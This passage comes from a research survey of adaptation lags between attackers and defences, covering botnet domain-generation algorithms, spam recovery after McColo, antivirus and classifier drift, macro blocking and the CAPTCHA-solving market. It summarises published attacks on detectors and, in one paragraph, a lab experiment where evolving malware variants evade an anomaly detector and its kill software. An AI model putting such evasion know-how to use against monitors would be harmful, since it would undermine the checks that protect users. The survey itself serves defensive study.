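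The evidence that a defense caused attackers to change is better here than in the spam archives. The coalition had blocked names in eight top-level domains, and version C spread its names over 110. Many of the added domains belonged to individual countries, whose registries were much harder to coordinate. SRI's researchers called the new version "a direct retort" to the blocking. The botnet's developers also followed security research closely. Version B used an encryption technique that its inventors had published only about ten weeks earlier.

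Defenders had four weeks to respond because the attackers had written the 1 April start date into the program. SRI published its first analysis on 8 March, and ICANN started contacting registries around the world. Microsoft wrote that the operators of all 110 top-level domains were cooperating by 1 April, but the Rendon Group wrote that the vast majority cooperated and a few said that blocking the names would break their national rules. There is no record of the attackers regaining control through the list of 50,000 names.

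On 10 and 17 March the coalition failed to register two domain names from the older lists, mostly through human error, and the attackers used them to install version C. The Rendon Group calls these the only known lapses, but SRI found evidence suggesting that the first updates, on 4 and 5 March, also came through domain names. How those updates got through remains unexplained. Nearly a million machines moved to version C in all. Most estimates put the whole botnet above five million machines, so blocking the domain names still kept the update from most of it.

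*Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) described how version C also let infected machines pass new code to each other. In April the attackers used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that close to a million people bought it, at $50 to $100 each. So the attackers were using a channel that avoided domain names 54 days after the announcement. They never used the new list to control infected machines.

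The attackers may have stopped trying to use the new list before observation ended, so it should not be treated as an ordinary censored case. The Rendon Group noted that the botnet's author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the attention. Some coalition members thought the list was a decoy to waste their time while the botnet relied on direct connections between machines. Asghari and colleagues found that the attackers had abandoned the botnet years before 2015, although nearly a million machines were still infected.

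The list was also less useful to the attackers than its size suggests. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names on a given day, so one registered name would reach about 1% of the machines. With *n* names registered, the share reached is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The attackers would have needed 69 domain names to reach half of their machines in a day, whereas a single name could reach every machine running version B.

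Suppose defenders miss one name in a thousand. With 250 names a day, they miss at least one on about 22% of days, and any missed name exposes all the machines. With 50,000 names, they miss about 50 every day, but an attacker who finds and registers all 50 reaches only about 40% of the machines. The longer list made it certain that defenders would miss some names, but each miss was much less serious. The bigger burden on defenders was dealing with over a hundred registries, some of which wanted a court order first.

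We can use a chronology this detailed to establish the order of events and put limits on how long each side took. We can't use it to infer how fast botnet operators usually adapt, especially as Conficker is famous partly because its developers fought back. We also can't infer what its developers would have done without the coalition. They had already moved from five top-level domains to eight before the registries got involved, so they might have kept extending the list anyway.

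### Srizbi returned without adapting

Conficker's opponents had just watched a smaller effort against another botnet, Srizbi, fail. Srizbi sent an estimated 40% of the world's spam and took its orders from servers at McColo, the hosting company that went offline on 11 November 2008. Its program contained a DGA as a fallback. If the infected machines lost contact with their servers, they looked for a small set of new domain names that changed every three days. The security firm FireEye worked out the algorithm and registered the names before the operators could.

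FireEye stopped registering Srizbi's domain names after about two weeks because of the cost. It had registered "a couple hundred", according to a company executive quoted in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008). On 25 November, the day after FireEye stopped, somebody else registered the next set of names and Srizbi resumed sending spam.

Neither the one-day lag after the block lapsed nor the two-week lag after the shutdown measures how quickly the attackers adapted. The fallback was in the program before McColo went offline, so the operators only had to wait for a domain name that nobody had taken. The one-day lag shows only how ready they were, while the longer one depended on how long FireEye was willing to pay for the block. If FireEye had paid for another month, the two-week lag would have been a month longer with no change in the attackers' skill.

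Even the upgrade that came with Srizbi's return was probably not a reaction to the shutdown. Keizer reported that the new servers immediately moved the machines to a new version. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) traced Srizbi by an unusual feature of how its machines opened network connections. It found that a second version had been active since late October, before the shutdown, and that only this version came back.

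The return was also less successful than it appears from the dates. About 100,000 machines could reach the new servers for some 13 hours before most of those servers went offline, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). Srizbi survived, but on a much smaller scale. At a Japanese company that Mori and colleagues monitored, its share of the spam fell from between 30% and 45% in the spring and summer of 2008 to between 2% and 8% in the first three months of 2009. A Microsoft update in February that removed Srizbi from infected computers may have helped keep it small.

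### How long spam took to recover after McColo

McColo had hosted the control servers of several spam botnets, and Google (2009) measured a drop in spam of about 70% when McColo went offline. Within days, a Swedish internet provider briefly reconnected McColo, and the operators of one botnet, Rustock, used the time to regain control of some of their machines by directing them to a server in Russia.

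Spam as a whole took longer to recover, and estimates of how long vary widely. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) collected two estimates for December from the email security firms IronPort and MessageLabs. Later estimates come from Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), eWeek's *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating*, and the networks that Mori and colleagues monitored.

| Who measured | When | Spam compared with before the shutdown |
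|---|---|---|
| IronPort | December 2008 | Less than half |
| MessageLabs | December 2008 | About two-thirds |
| MessageLabs | February 2009 | Back to its earlier level |
| Google | Second half of March 2009 | Back to its earlier level |
| IronPort | About March 2009 | 70–75% |
| Mori and colleagues, research network | April 2009 | Nearly back |
| Mori and colleagues, Japanese company | More than four months after the shutdown | About half of its peak |

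Spammers needed about four months to recover according to Google's figure, but spam at the Japanese company was still below its old level in early May, six months after the shutdown. Each firm saw the spam sent to its own customers, and botnets send to different lists of addresses, so there may be no single recovery time.

Cutting off a hosting company removes equipment, which spammers can replace without learning to evade anything, so the recovery isn't an adaptation lag. Mori and colleagues thought that many of Srizbi's customers had moved to other botnets. Google saw signs that operators were building botnets to survive another shutdown, but it inferred this from the pattern of spam volumes and couldn't observe the change directly.

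### Detectors that look for generated names

Attackers' responses to statistical detectors are harder to date, because these detectors target all botnets at once and no single attacker responds to them. The first widely studied DGAs, used by Srizbi, Conficker and the spam botnet Kraken, date from 2008. *Detecting Algorithmically Generated Malicious Domain Names* (Yadav, Reddy and colleagues, 2010) presented one of the earliest statistical detectors, which looked for groups of names whose letters were distributed differently from those in ordinary names. Pleiades, a detector that starts from failed lookups, followed in 2012.

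Domain names made of real words are harder for this kind of detector to catch because their letters look ordinary. In 2013 Jason Geffner of the security firm CrowdStrike described a malware family that made names by joining pairs of English words, and by 2014 another family, Matsnu, was also building names from words. If these names were a reaction to the 2010 detector, the lag between the detector and Geffner's description was about three years.

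The word-based names may not have been a response to published detectors. Yadav and colleagues had themselves described how Kraken built pronounceable names and gave them English endings such as "-ment" and "-ship", so some operators were avoiding random-looking names before anyone had published a detector for them. They may have wanted to get past people reading network logs, or past a private detector that left no public record. Neural networks that classify single names came into use around 2016, after the word-based names, so the lag relative to those detectors is negative.

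Researchers have also attacked these detectors. In *DeepDGA* (2016), Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar trained one neural network to generate domain names and another to detect them, each learning from the other. The generated names became harder to detect, and the researchers could use them as training examples to strengthen other detectors. Because this was a laboratory result, it can date a first bypass but not when real attackers used the method.

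The same is true of the best-documented attack on Pleiades. Pleiades first groups the machines and names involved in failed domain lookups, then classifies each group by the properties of its names. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Monrose and colleagues attacked the grouping step using records from a US telecommunications company, a US university and a feed of known threats. They assumed that attackers would know how the detector worked, since such designs are often public, but that the weakest attacker would have data only from public sources and its own infected machines.

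That attacker made 84% of the groups too noisy to be useful in one attack and avoided being grouped 75% of the time in another. Simple changes to the detector cut these figures to 0.2% and 25%. The attacks took little effort, so the five years between Pleiades and this first published bypass are probably a poor measure of how hard it was to bypass. Several of the researchers had helped to build Pleiades, and the date depends largely on when they decided to test it.

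Operators have since begun using DGAs without putting the algorithm in the malware. They run it privately and register all the names it produces, in bulk. Researchers then have no code to help them predict the next names and no failed lookups to spot. The security company Infoblox calls these registered DGAs. In July 2024 it reported that a group it named Revolver Rabbit had registered more than 500,000 domains this way, paying over $1 million in fees. Many such domains serve scams, advertising and phishing, so they are only partly successors to the old botnet names.

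Attackers still register domains in bulk, on a scale that makes checking names by hand impossible. In 2025 Infoblox, which sells protection against malicious domains, counted roughly 100 million newly observed domains over a year and classed about a quarter of them as malicious or suspicious. That total includes domains that people chose by hand. But the cost of registration has shifted from defenders to attackers since 2008, when FireEye gave up on Srizbi because it couldn't afford a few hundred names. Srizbi's operators needed only one name that the defenders had missed, whereas an operator who registers every generated name has to pay for all of them.

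## Antivirus records and tests in time order

A malware author can produce a new file for almost nothing, whereas replacing a blocked domain name costs money. Antivirus records therefore show some of the fastest adaptation anywhere if every new file counts as an adaptation, but much slower adaptation if only changes in what the malware does are counted.

### Why a new file is cheap

Antivirus products combine several kinds of detection:

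- **Signatures** match specific features of malware that analysts have already examined, such as a sequence of bytes. The simplest kind is a hash, a short code computed from a file's entire contents.
- **Heuristics** are looser rules about features that many malicious programs share, so they can catch a file that nobody has examined.
- **Behavioural detection** watches what a program does when it runs, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute.
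- **Machine-learning classifiers** learn from millions of files which combinations of features tend to be malicious.

Changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, and software can do this automatically for every copy. Changing what the program does is harder, because ransomware must still lock people's files to earn money. *Tracking Cyber Adversaries with Adaptive Indicators of Compromise* (Doak, Ingram and colleagues, 2017) describes other clues that are as fragile as a hash. For example, if defenders block a server's address, the attacker can use another server. According to *Getting Ahead of the Arms Race* (Menéndez, Clark and Barr, 2021), defenders have the more expensive job, partly because they must avoid blocking legitimate programs.

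Malware authors can also test their files before release. In 2008 Boris Lau of the security company Sophos reported that authors were systematically running their files through online scanners to find versions the scanners missed. A file tested this way evades detection on the day of its release, so a lag measured from the release would be zero, however long the author spent on the file.

### How often malware families changed their files

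In its *2017 Annual Cybersecurity Report*, the technology company Cisco (2017) tried to measure how quickly malware changes. As Weis and Wigley explained on the company's blog, its researchers followed well-known malware families from November 2015 to October 2016, looking for changes in the type of file that delivers the malware and for new files generated to avoid detection by hash. Cisco called the measure "time to evolve", but the results for the main families are mostly file ages and counts of delivery methods, not intervals between changes.

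| Family | Age of files when detected | Median time to detection, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Locky (ransomware) | 74% under a day old in July 2016 | Just under 5 hours |
| Nemucod (installs other malware) | Nearly all under a day old in September and October 2016 | 7 hours |
| Kryptik (banking malware) | Wide range, especially in the first half of 2016 | Under 9 hours |
| Adwind (gives remote control of a computer) | Wide range for most of the year, then mostly one to two days | 13 hours |

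Time to detection runs from when an unknown file starts on a customer's machine to when Cisco judges it malicious. Locky's median was about 116 hours in November 2015 and later fell to a few hours, so its operators had much less time to use each file. Kryptik and Adwind took longer to detect for most of the year, and their operators kept using older files. Cisco concluded that attackers keep files they know are hard to detect. Nemucod's operators also changed their delivery methods, using more than 15 combinations of file name and content type on the web alone.

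A case in Cisco's 2017 midyear report looks more like a reaction. The operators of Ramnit, malware that steals banking details, relied for several months on files at least 90 days old, but by April 2017 more than half of their files were under a day old. Cisco's median time to detect Ramnit fell from 21 hours in March to about five by the start of May. Cisco thought the operators had probably switched because defenders had become better at catching the old files. If so, they took at most a month or two to react, though monthly figures are too coarse to show which side changed first.

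But when Nemucod's operators began to use more old files in 2017, Cisco gave nearly the same explanation and suggested that defenders might have become better at catching new ones. Better detection explains little if it can account for shifts toward both newer and older files. Cisco also sells detection products, so it has an interest in crediting them.

The file ages don't measure how quickly attackers adapted to detectors. Software that makes a fresh file for every victim keeps the ages under a day whether or not any detector has changed. The figures also leave out files that Cisco never recognised as malicious, which are the ones that evaded it best.

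### Microsoft's block on macros

Making new versions of a malicious file doesn't help attackers when a defence doesn't depend on what the file's code does. Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and criminals had long used them to install malware. On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. Unlike a detector, the block stops harmless macros along with malicious ones, so attackers can't get past it by making a macro look more innocent. They have to either persuade the user to remove the block or deliver the malware in another kind of file.

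Microsoft began the rollout with preview users in April, paused it in early July after complaints and resumed it later that month. The email security company Proofpoint, in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), compared the attacks it tracked in October 2021 and June 2022. Use of attachments with macros fell about 66%, while use of container files, such as ISO and RAR archives, rose nearly 175%.

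The switch was therefore well under way less than five months after the announcement, before Microsoft had finished the rollout. Some of the decline may even have come before February, because Microsoft had announced limits on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021. This is still a better before-and-after case than most, because the block has a public date and attackers moved to file types it didn't cover. But attackers may respond more slowly to detectors, because a detector that catches 80% of malicious macros leaves them some reason to keep using macros, and its owner doesn't usually announce in advance when it will start working.

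### Old classifiers on new malware

Researchers can also measure how long a malware classifier stays useful by freezing it and testing it on later files, much as Guerra and colleagues did with SpamAssassin. Many studies instead mix files from all years, train a classifier on some and test it on the rest. The classifier has therefore trained on relatives of the malware it is tested on, including families that didn't exist at the start of the period.

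Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extension of *TESSERACT* (2018), set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file has to be older than every test file.
- The malicious and legitimate files in each part of the test have to come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may just learn to tell old files from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test has to be realistic, which for Android apps is about 10%.

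They applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps, training two classifiers on apps from 2014 and testing them on each month from 2015 to 2018. Drebin is a fairly simple classifier that looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

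F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To sum up a longer period, Kan and colleagues average the monthly scores, giving the first and last months half weight. With a score P for each of N months, this is:

AUT = [½P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ₋₁ + ½Pₙ] ÷ (N − 1), where n = N

They call it AUT, for "area under time", and a classifier with a perfect score every month would get 1.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
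|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Over the first two years, most of Drebin's alarms were still correct (average precision 0.85), but it missed about half of the malware (average recall 0.49).

How long a detector takes to decline depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Drebin's three-month average first dropped below 0.7 in months 10 to 12, and below 0.5 in months 22 to 24. A single half-life would describe the decline badly because it wasn't smooth. The average fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months.

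Later studies have found similar declines over longer periods. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Classifiers that used features of the apps' files had F1 scores of about 90% on apps from the training period, about 40% on apps from the next few years, and between 28% and 36% on later ones. Classifiers that used features recorded while the apps were running did no better, with scores falling from about 80% to about 30%.

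That is compatible with the idea that behaviour is hard to change, because the recorded features include the domain names an app contacted and the names of the files it used, which are about as easy to replace as a hash. A classifier trained on records of running programs can therefore still rely mostly on superficial features.

F1 also overstates how much worse the classifiers had become at telling malicious apps from legitimate ones. Kamol and colleagues report the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious app as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. For the file features, this fell only from about 98% to between 80% and 85%. The old classifiers could still rank apps fairly well, so an owner might have recovered some of the lost performance by moving the threshold for flagging an app, without retraining.

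In 2026 some researchers reported detectors whose accuracy barely fell over time. *Moirae* (2026) tested older detectors on apps from 2017 to 2021 and found that the accuracy of one of them, CL-Malware, fell from 92% to 62%. The Moirae system, which uses several language-model agents to examine each app, stayed between about 87% and 92%. *MARD* (2026) reported similar stability for another such system.

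There are two reasons for caution about these results. A language model's training data may have included descriptions of malware from the test years, which would break the first of TESSERACT's rules. Also, *MARD* reported 71% accuracy for CL-Malware in 2021, about ten points higher than *Moirae* reported for the same detector and year. If the experimental set-up can change a result by that much, small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better.

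*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several ways owners can slow a classifier's decay, such as withholding verdicts on unfamiliar files and retraining on a mix of typical and unusual samples. With regular retraining on two-month windows, the classifiers in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) stayed at about 98% accuracy for four malware families, but accuracy for a fifth dropped to 60% in the middle of the year.

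### What the decay measures

It would be a mistake to read these curves as the speed at which attackers adapted. Nobody deployed the copy of Drebin that Kan and colleagues trained, so no malware author in 2017 was trying to evade it. Authors may have been evading commercial scanners that used similar features, but the scores would have fallen for other reasons too:

- **Families come and go.** Criminals abandon malware that has stopped making money and start new projects, and a classifier does worse on families that it hasn't seen.
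- **Legitimate software changes.** Drebin's false positives rose from 596 in the first two test years to 2,605 in the last two. The later years probably contain more apps, but new kinds of ordinary app are also likely to confuse an old classifier.
- **The mix of samples changes.** *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found worse results on newer apps but warned that legitimate apps made up 85% of the first half of its test set and only 33% of the second.

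The share of malware in the test data can greatly change a detector's score. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on data that was 90% malware, it scored 0.39 on later apps if a realistic 10% of them were malware, and 0.80 if 90% were.

The tests also omit or mislabel the most successful adaptations, because their labels come from antivirus engines. Both *TESSERACT* and *McNdroid* count an app as malicious if at least four engines flag it, and as legitimate if none do. A malicious app that evaded every engine would count as legitimate, and a classifier that flagged it would be penalized for a false positive.

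*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes changes in malware from the effect of those changes on a classifier. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018) used the effect on classifiers to estimate the changes in malware. For each month from January 2017 to April 2018, they collected 3 million Windows programs that had first appeared that month and trained a separate neural network on them. They designed the networks to report low confidence when a file was unlike anything in their training data. They then ran each network on the files from all the later months.

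The share of files that looked very familiar fell by about four percentage points a quarter, while the share that looked very unfamiliar rose by only about one. Harang and Ducau concluded that the drift came mostly from old malware disappearing and much less from new malware being different. They compared nine common families with their earlier versions and found that only one, a form of Ramnit, might have changed much. So criminals could replace their files every day while the programs looked almost the same to a classifier.

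The ransomware WannaCry first appeared in the data in March 2017, but the network trained on January's files classed 56% of the later WannaCry samples as very familiar and detected more than 99.9% of those. WannaCry's resemblance to earlier ransomware probably helped. Another family, HWorld, shared much less with January's files, and the same network classed only 3% of its samples as very familiar.

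Harang and Ducau inferred that few malware authors in 2018 were using techniques aimed at machine-learning detectors. That seems reasonable for the period, though both worked for Sophos, and their files included legitimate programs, which also change. Malware families can also change over time. In *AndroTruth* (2025), classifiers trained on older samples were much worse at naming the family of newer ones than when old and new samples were shuffled together before being split for training and testing, even though the list of families stayed the same.

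### Measuring both sides at once

Tests against a frozen detector show how attackers adapt but not how defenders do, and real defenders keep updating. In 2019, Mireles and colleagues proposed measures that cover both attackers and defenders. Two of these, described earlier, are the time until a party changes anything (*generation time*) and the time until it makes a change that works (*effective generation time*). The response times of 49, 69 and 441 days were effective generation times for Snort, a network monitor that is similar to antivirus software but not the same.

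A third measure, *lagging-behind time*, is how old attacks have to be before the current defence copes with them. Suppose a scanner catches 40% of this month's malware, 70% of last month's and 95% of malware from two months ago. If the owner considers 90% acceptable, the scanner lags two months behind. In symbols, it is the smallest delay λ for which

D(t, t − λ) ≥ ε

at every time t, where D(t, t − λ) is the share of attacks from time t − λ that the defence at time t detects, and ε is the acceptable share.

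Mireles and colleagues put Snort's lag at 1.14 years for the three hacking contests, but this number deserves little weight. Snort detected less than a fifth of the contest attacks on average, so they had to set the acceptable share at just 12%. They also had only three days of attacks, all against one team. And they describe the 1.14 years as the point where average detection falls below 12%, whereas their definition uses the point where it reaches the acceptable share.

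Their results from the decoy machines are more informative. Most Snort updates improved detection most for fairly old attacks, and even the two quickest came 59 and 65 days after the attacks they best matched. Detection rose and fell by as much as ten percentage points, but the net gain over the whole period was about 0.01%. Mireles and colleagues call this a stalemate, and it resembles the one between spammers and SpamAssassin. Some updates made detection of an old attack worse, because Snort's developers sometimes deleted rules to reduce false positives.

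### Malware and a detector that adapt to each other

None of the contests behind these records was designed as an experiment. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a technical report dated 11 September 2026, describes one that was set up in a laboratory. The attacker was a small self-directed program with many possible variants. The defender was a detector that had learned the normal patterns of activity on a machine, together with software that shut down whatever it identified as malicious. Luo ran them on isolated virtual machines and counted the variants that survived and completed their tasks.

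Luo first tested 12 combinations of variant and defence level against ordinary rule-based defences. None triggered an alert and every variant survived, so the results gave no basis for selecting one variant over another. When Luo switched to the detector that looked for abnormal behaviour, none of the nine variants in the next round survived. By the fourth generation, one of eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs and finished its tasks, and the regular patrols never caught it. Another survived two of three runs.

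The first round matches what Cisco saw in Adwind and Ramnit, whose operators kept using their old files as long as they worked. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a detector that doesn't catch them, so a long period without adaptation after deployment can mean that the detector is either very good or useless.

The surviving variant is weaker evidence about how fast real malware would adapt. Luo describes the selection as blind, but chose which features could vary after studying how earlier variants were eliminated. The surviving variant also got through only one full sweep of the machine, and Luo has not yet tested it against several. The experiment can't be used to measure the attackers' lag in days, because Luo decided when each new generation began.

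## CAPTCHAs, published breaks and the price of solving

Spammers and malware authors get past a detector by changing what they send. That doesn't work against a CAPTCHA, which gives the visitor a test, such as typing out distorted letters or picking the photographs that show a bus. To get a program past it, an attacker needs software that can do the task or a person paid to do it.

According to the United Nations University, the search engine AltaVista deployed the first known CAPTCHA in 1997, and spam through the form it protected fell by 95%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the name in 2000, as an acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Yahoo adopted one because programs were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute to send junk mail.

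### Tests that fail when machines improve

The Carnegie Mellon group wanted each CAPTCHA to rest on a problem that AI researchers hadn't solved, so that either the test would keep programs out or somebody would beat it and advance the science. A CAPTCHA can therefore fail because of people who have no interest in attacking it, since it stops working once ordinary software can do the task. A spam filter, by contrast, keeps catching last year's spam for as long as spammers send it.

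The first well-known break came from computer vision researchers. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a program that correctly read EZ-Gimpy, the CAPTCHA that Yahoo used, 92% of the time. EZ-Gimpy showed one distorted English word against a cluttered background. On Gimpy, a harder version that asked for three words from a jumble of about seven, the program succeeded 33% of the time. Mori and Malik had built the method to recognise objects in general, and their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists finding people in photographs and matching handwritten digits among its other uses. Manuel Blum, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, was delighted. *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News, quotes Udi Manber of Yahoo as saying that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

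Distorted text lost the rest of its usefulness as a defence in much the same way. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) cites 2013 work on reading house numbers in street photographs as evidence that software could solve even the difficult text CAPTCHAs. It also describes a 2014 program that, without being tailored to each scheme, had success rates from 5% to 55% on the text schemes its developers tried. By June 2026, leading general-purpose models could read distorted text easily. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), four of the eight models tested got every text CAPTCHA right.

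The lag from a CAPTCHA's deployment to its defeat thus depends on how hard a task its designers picked. Suppose software could first read distorted letters in 2014. A text CAPTCHA from 2004 would have lasted ten years and one from 2013 only one year, though attackers were no faster in the second case. Neither figure is an adaptation lag of the kind measured for spammers, because nobody had to react to the CAPTCHA.

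### Demonstrations and real abuse

The first demonstrated break, of EZ-Gimpy, received press coverage in November 2002, less than three years after Carnegie Mellon introduced the term CAPTCHA. Yahoo replaced EZ-Gimpy in August 2004, 21 months after the coverage. By then Moy, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, had raised the success rate against it to 99%. Yahoo's slow response may mean that few spammers had a working program, but there is no good record of how many did.

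The best evidence on real attackers comes from *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), for which Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought and tested the attackers' tools and services. One tool was Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on web forums. Its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four popular forum packages. The developers of two of them, phpBB and vBulletin, released versions that defeated it shortly afterwards. By June 2010, Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one major package.

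reCAPTCHA, a large provider of text puzzles to websites, responded to a published break within 40 days. On 15 December 2009 a blog reported that a program by Jonathan Wilkins could read its puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues measured the program's success at 30% on puzzles from early 2008 and 18% on those in use when it was released. By 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and Wilkins's program never caught up with the new ones.

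It is harder to date when attackers adapted to webmail CAPTCHAs. Two researchers published an attack on Microsoft's text CAPTCHA in 2008, but spammers didn't need it because they could hire people to solve the puzzles. In September 2006, the security company Symantec had already described an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver. Motoyama and colleagues later signed up as workers at two solving services and watched the jobs for 82 days. Microsoft's CAPTCHA was the most common at both, making up 26% of the puzzles at one and 43% at the other. At least some of the real abuse of Microsoft's CAPTCHA therefore relied on paid solvers, so the date of the academic attack is weak evidence of when that abuse began.

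Asirra, a Microsoft design that asked visitors to tell cats from dogs, has the clearest dates. A researcher broke it within a year of its publication in 2007. Microsoft nevertheless put it on one of its websites, Club Bing, on 8 December 2009. Forty days later, on 17 January 2010, a solving service called DeCaptcher began selling Asirra solutions produced by human workers.

Google announced its image version of reCAPTCHA in December 2014. Sivakorn and colleagues ran their software on 2,235 of Google's live puzzles and solved 70.8% of them, at about 19 seconds each. The often-quoted figure of 83.5% is for 200 of Facebook's puzzles. Those were easier for the software because the wrong images looked nothing like the right ones, whereas Google might surround a picture of one food with pictures of other foods.

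| CAPTCHA | In use from | Researcher's demonstration | Use or sale in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy (Yahoo) | 2000 at the earliest | By November 2002; lag under 3 years | Unknown |
| Standard forum CAPTCHAs | Various dates | Unknown | October 2008, by software; lag unknown |
| reCAPTCHA text, early 2008 version | Early 2008 or before | December 2009; lag nearly 2 years or more | Unknown |
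| Asirra on Club Bing | 8 December 2009 | 2008, before the clock starts | 17 January 2010, by paid people; lag 40 days |
| reCAPTCHA images | December 2014 | 2016; lag 1 to 2 years | By 2016, by paid people; lag about 2 years at most |
| Facebook images | Shortly before the 2016 study | 2016; lag unknown | Unknown |

The dates of the demonstrations depend on when someone decided to try breaking a CAPTCHA, as with the attack on the botnet detector Pleiades. Mori and Malik used EZ-Gimpy to test their vision methods, and a different group might have broken it a year earlier or never tried. Publication also comes months after the work, and researchers who fail to break a CAPTCHA may not publish, which would bias any pooled estimate.

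A CAPTCHA marked "Unknown" in the last column may still have been broken. Attackers have good reason to keep a working program secret, because well-run sites monitor their overall pass rate and change their puzzles when it shifts. Motoyama and colleagues found one developer asking $6,500 for a program to solve the reCAPTCHA of the time, but they didn't buy it, so nobody outside that market knows whether it worked.

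### The price of a solved CAPTCHA

A customer's program sends a puzzle to a solving service, a worker types the answer, and the service returns it in time to complete the form. Motoyama and colleagues sent puzzles to eight such services for up to 133 days in 2009 and 2010. The median answer took 14 seconds, and for most of the services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct.

Workers' pay fell by more than 90% in four years as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The prices customers paid then changed much less. Krebs on Security found one service charging $1 for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs (2010) and another charging the same, with 500 to 1,000 workers online (2012). The security company F5 gives later but undated prices for a third service, which charged about four times as much for reCAPTCHA as for ordinary puzzles.

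| Date | Workers' pay per 1,000 | Customers' price per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | About $10 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2009 | $1 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2009–2010 | $0.50–$1 | $1–$20 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| November 2010 | – | $1 | Krebs on Security |
| January 2012 | – | $1 | Krebs on Security |
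| By 2016 | – | $2 (reCAPTCHA images) | Sivakorn and colleagues |
| Undated | – | $0.75 (ordinary), $2.99 (reCAPTCHA) | F5 |

Cheap labour also made it less worthwhile to write software that could solve CAPTCHAs. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to develop and solves 30% of the puzzles it tries, while workers charge 50 cents per 1,000. The program pays for itself only after:

$10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20 million solved CAPTCHAs, or about 67 million attempts

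The site would probably have changed its puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that new programs stopped working too quickly and called them "a big waste of time." The researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage against solving software, whereas attackers usually have it with spam and malware. A website could switch to a new kind of puzzle quickly, but teaching a machine to recognise it was harder.

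Changing the puzzles did much less to stop human solvers. Motoyama and colleagues made their own version of Asirra and sent it to the solving services without warning. Workers at the most expensive service, which charged $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs in early 2010, solved an average of 40% of the puzzles over 12 days and improved during that time. Most of the other services solved less than 7%, so adaptable workers cost more.

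With a market like this there may be no single moment of defeat. From 2006 somebody could pay to get past a text CAPTCHA at about a cent a time, and by 2010 at a tenth of a cent, although no one had broken the test in the sense its designers had in mind. What matters is whether getting past is worth the price. Motoyama and colleagues worked this out for spam, using an estimate from other research that each message brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a new email account costs a tenth of a cent, so the spammer breaks even after:

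$0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100 messages

The CAPTCHA works if the email provider closes the account before the spammer breaks even, which the researchers estimated would take 100 messages. They warned that the revenue estimate came from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the true break-even point could be far from 100.

Someone testing stolen passwords can afford much more. In an example from F5, trying a million passwords costs about $1,000 in CAPTCHA solving and opens 15,000 accounts, or about seven cents per account. The same CAPTCHA may therefore stop the spammer but barely affect the password thief. A CAPTCHA stops deterring each type of abuse when the price of solving it falls below what the attacker expects to earn. That happens at different times for different types of abuse, and for some it may never happen.

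The price also depends on what else the site checks. Google began to ask for confirmation by text message when someone opened several accounts from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per 1,000, then became hard to buy at any price. If that is right, the extra check did far more than a new puzzle could have.

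### People, bots and AI agents

By the mid-2010s, software was catching up with the paid workers. Sivakorn and colleagues sent 700 of Google's image puzzles to DeCaptcher, whose workers solved 321 (46%). The researchers' software solved about 67% of the same puzzles with online image services and 42% without them. The workers may have improved later, because the puzzles were new to them and 88 answers came too late.

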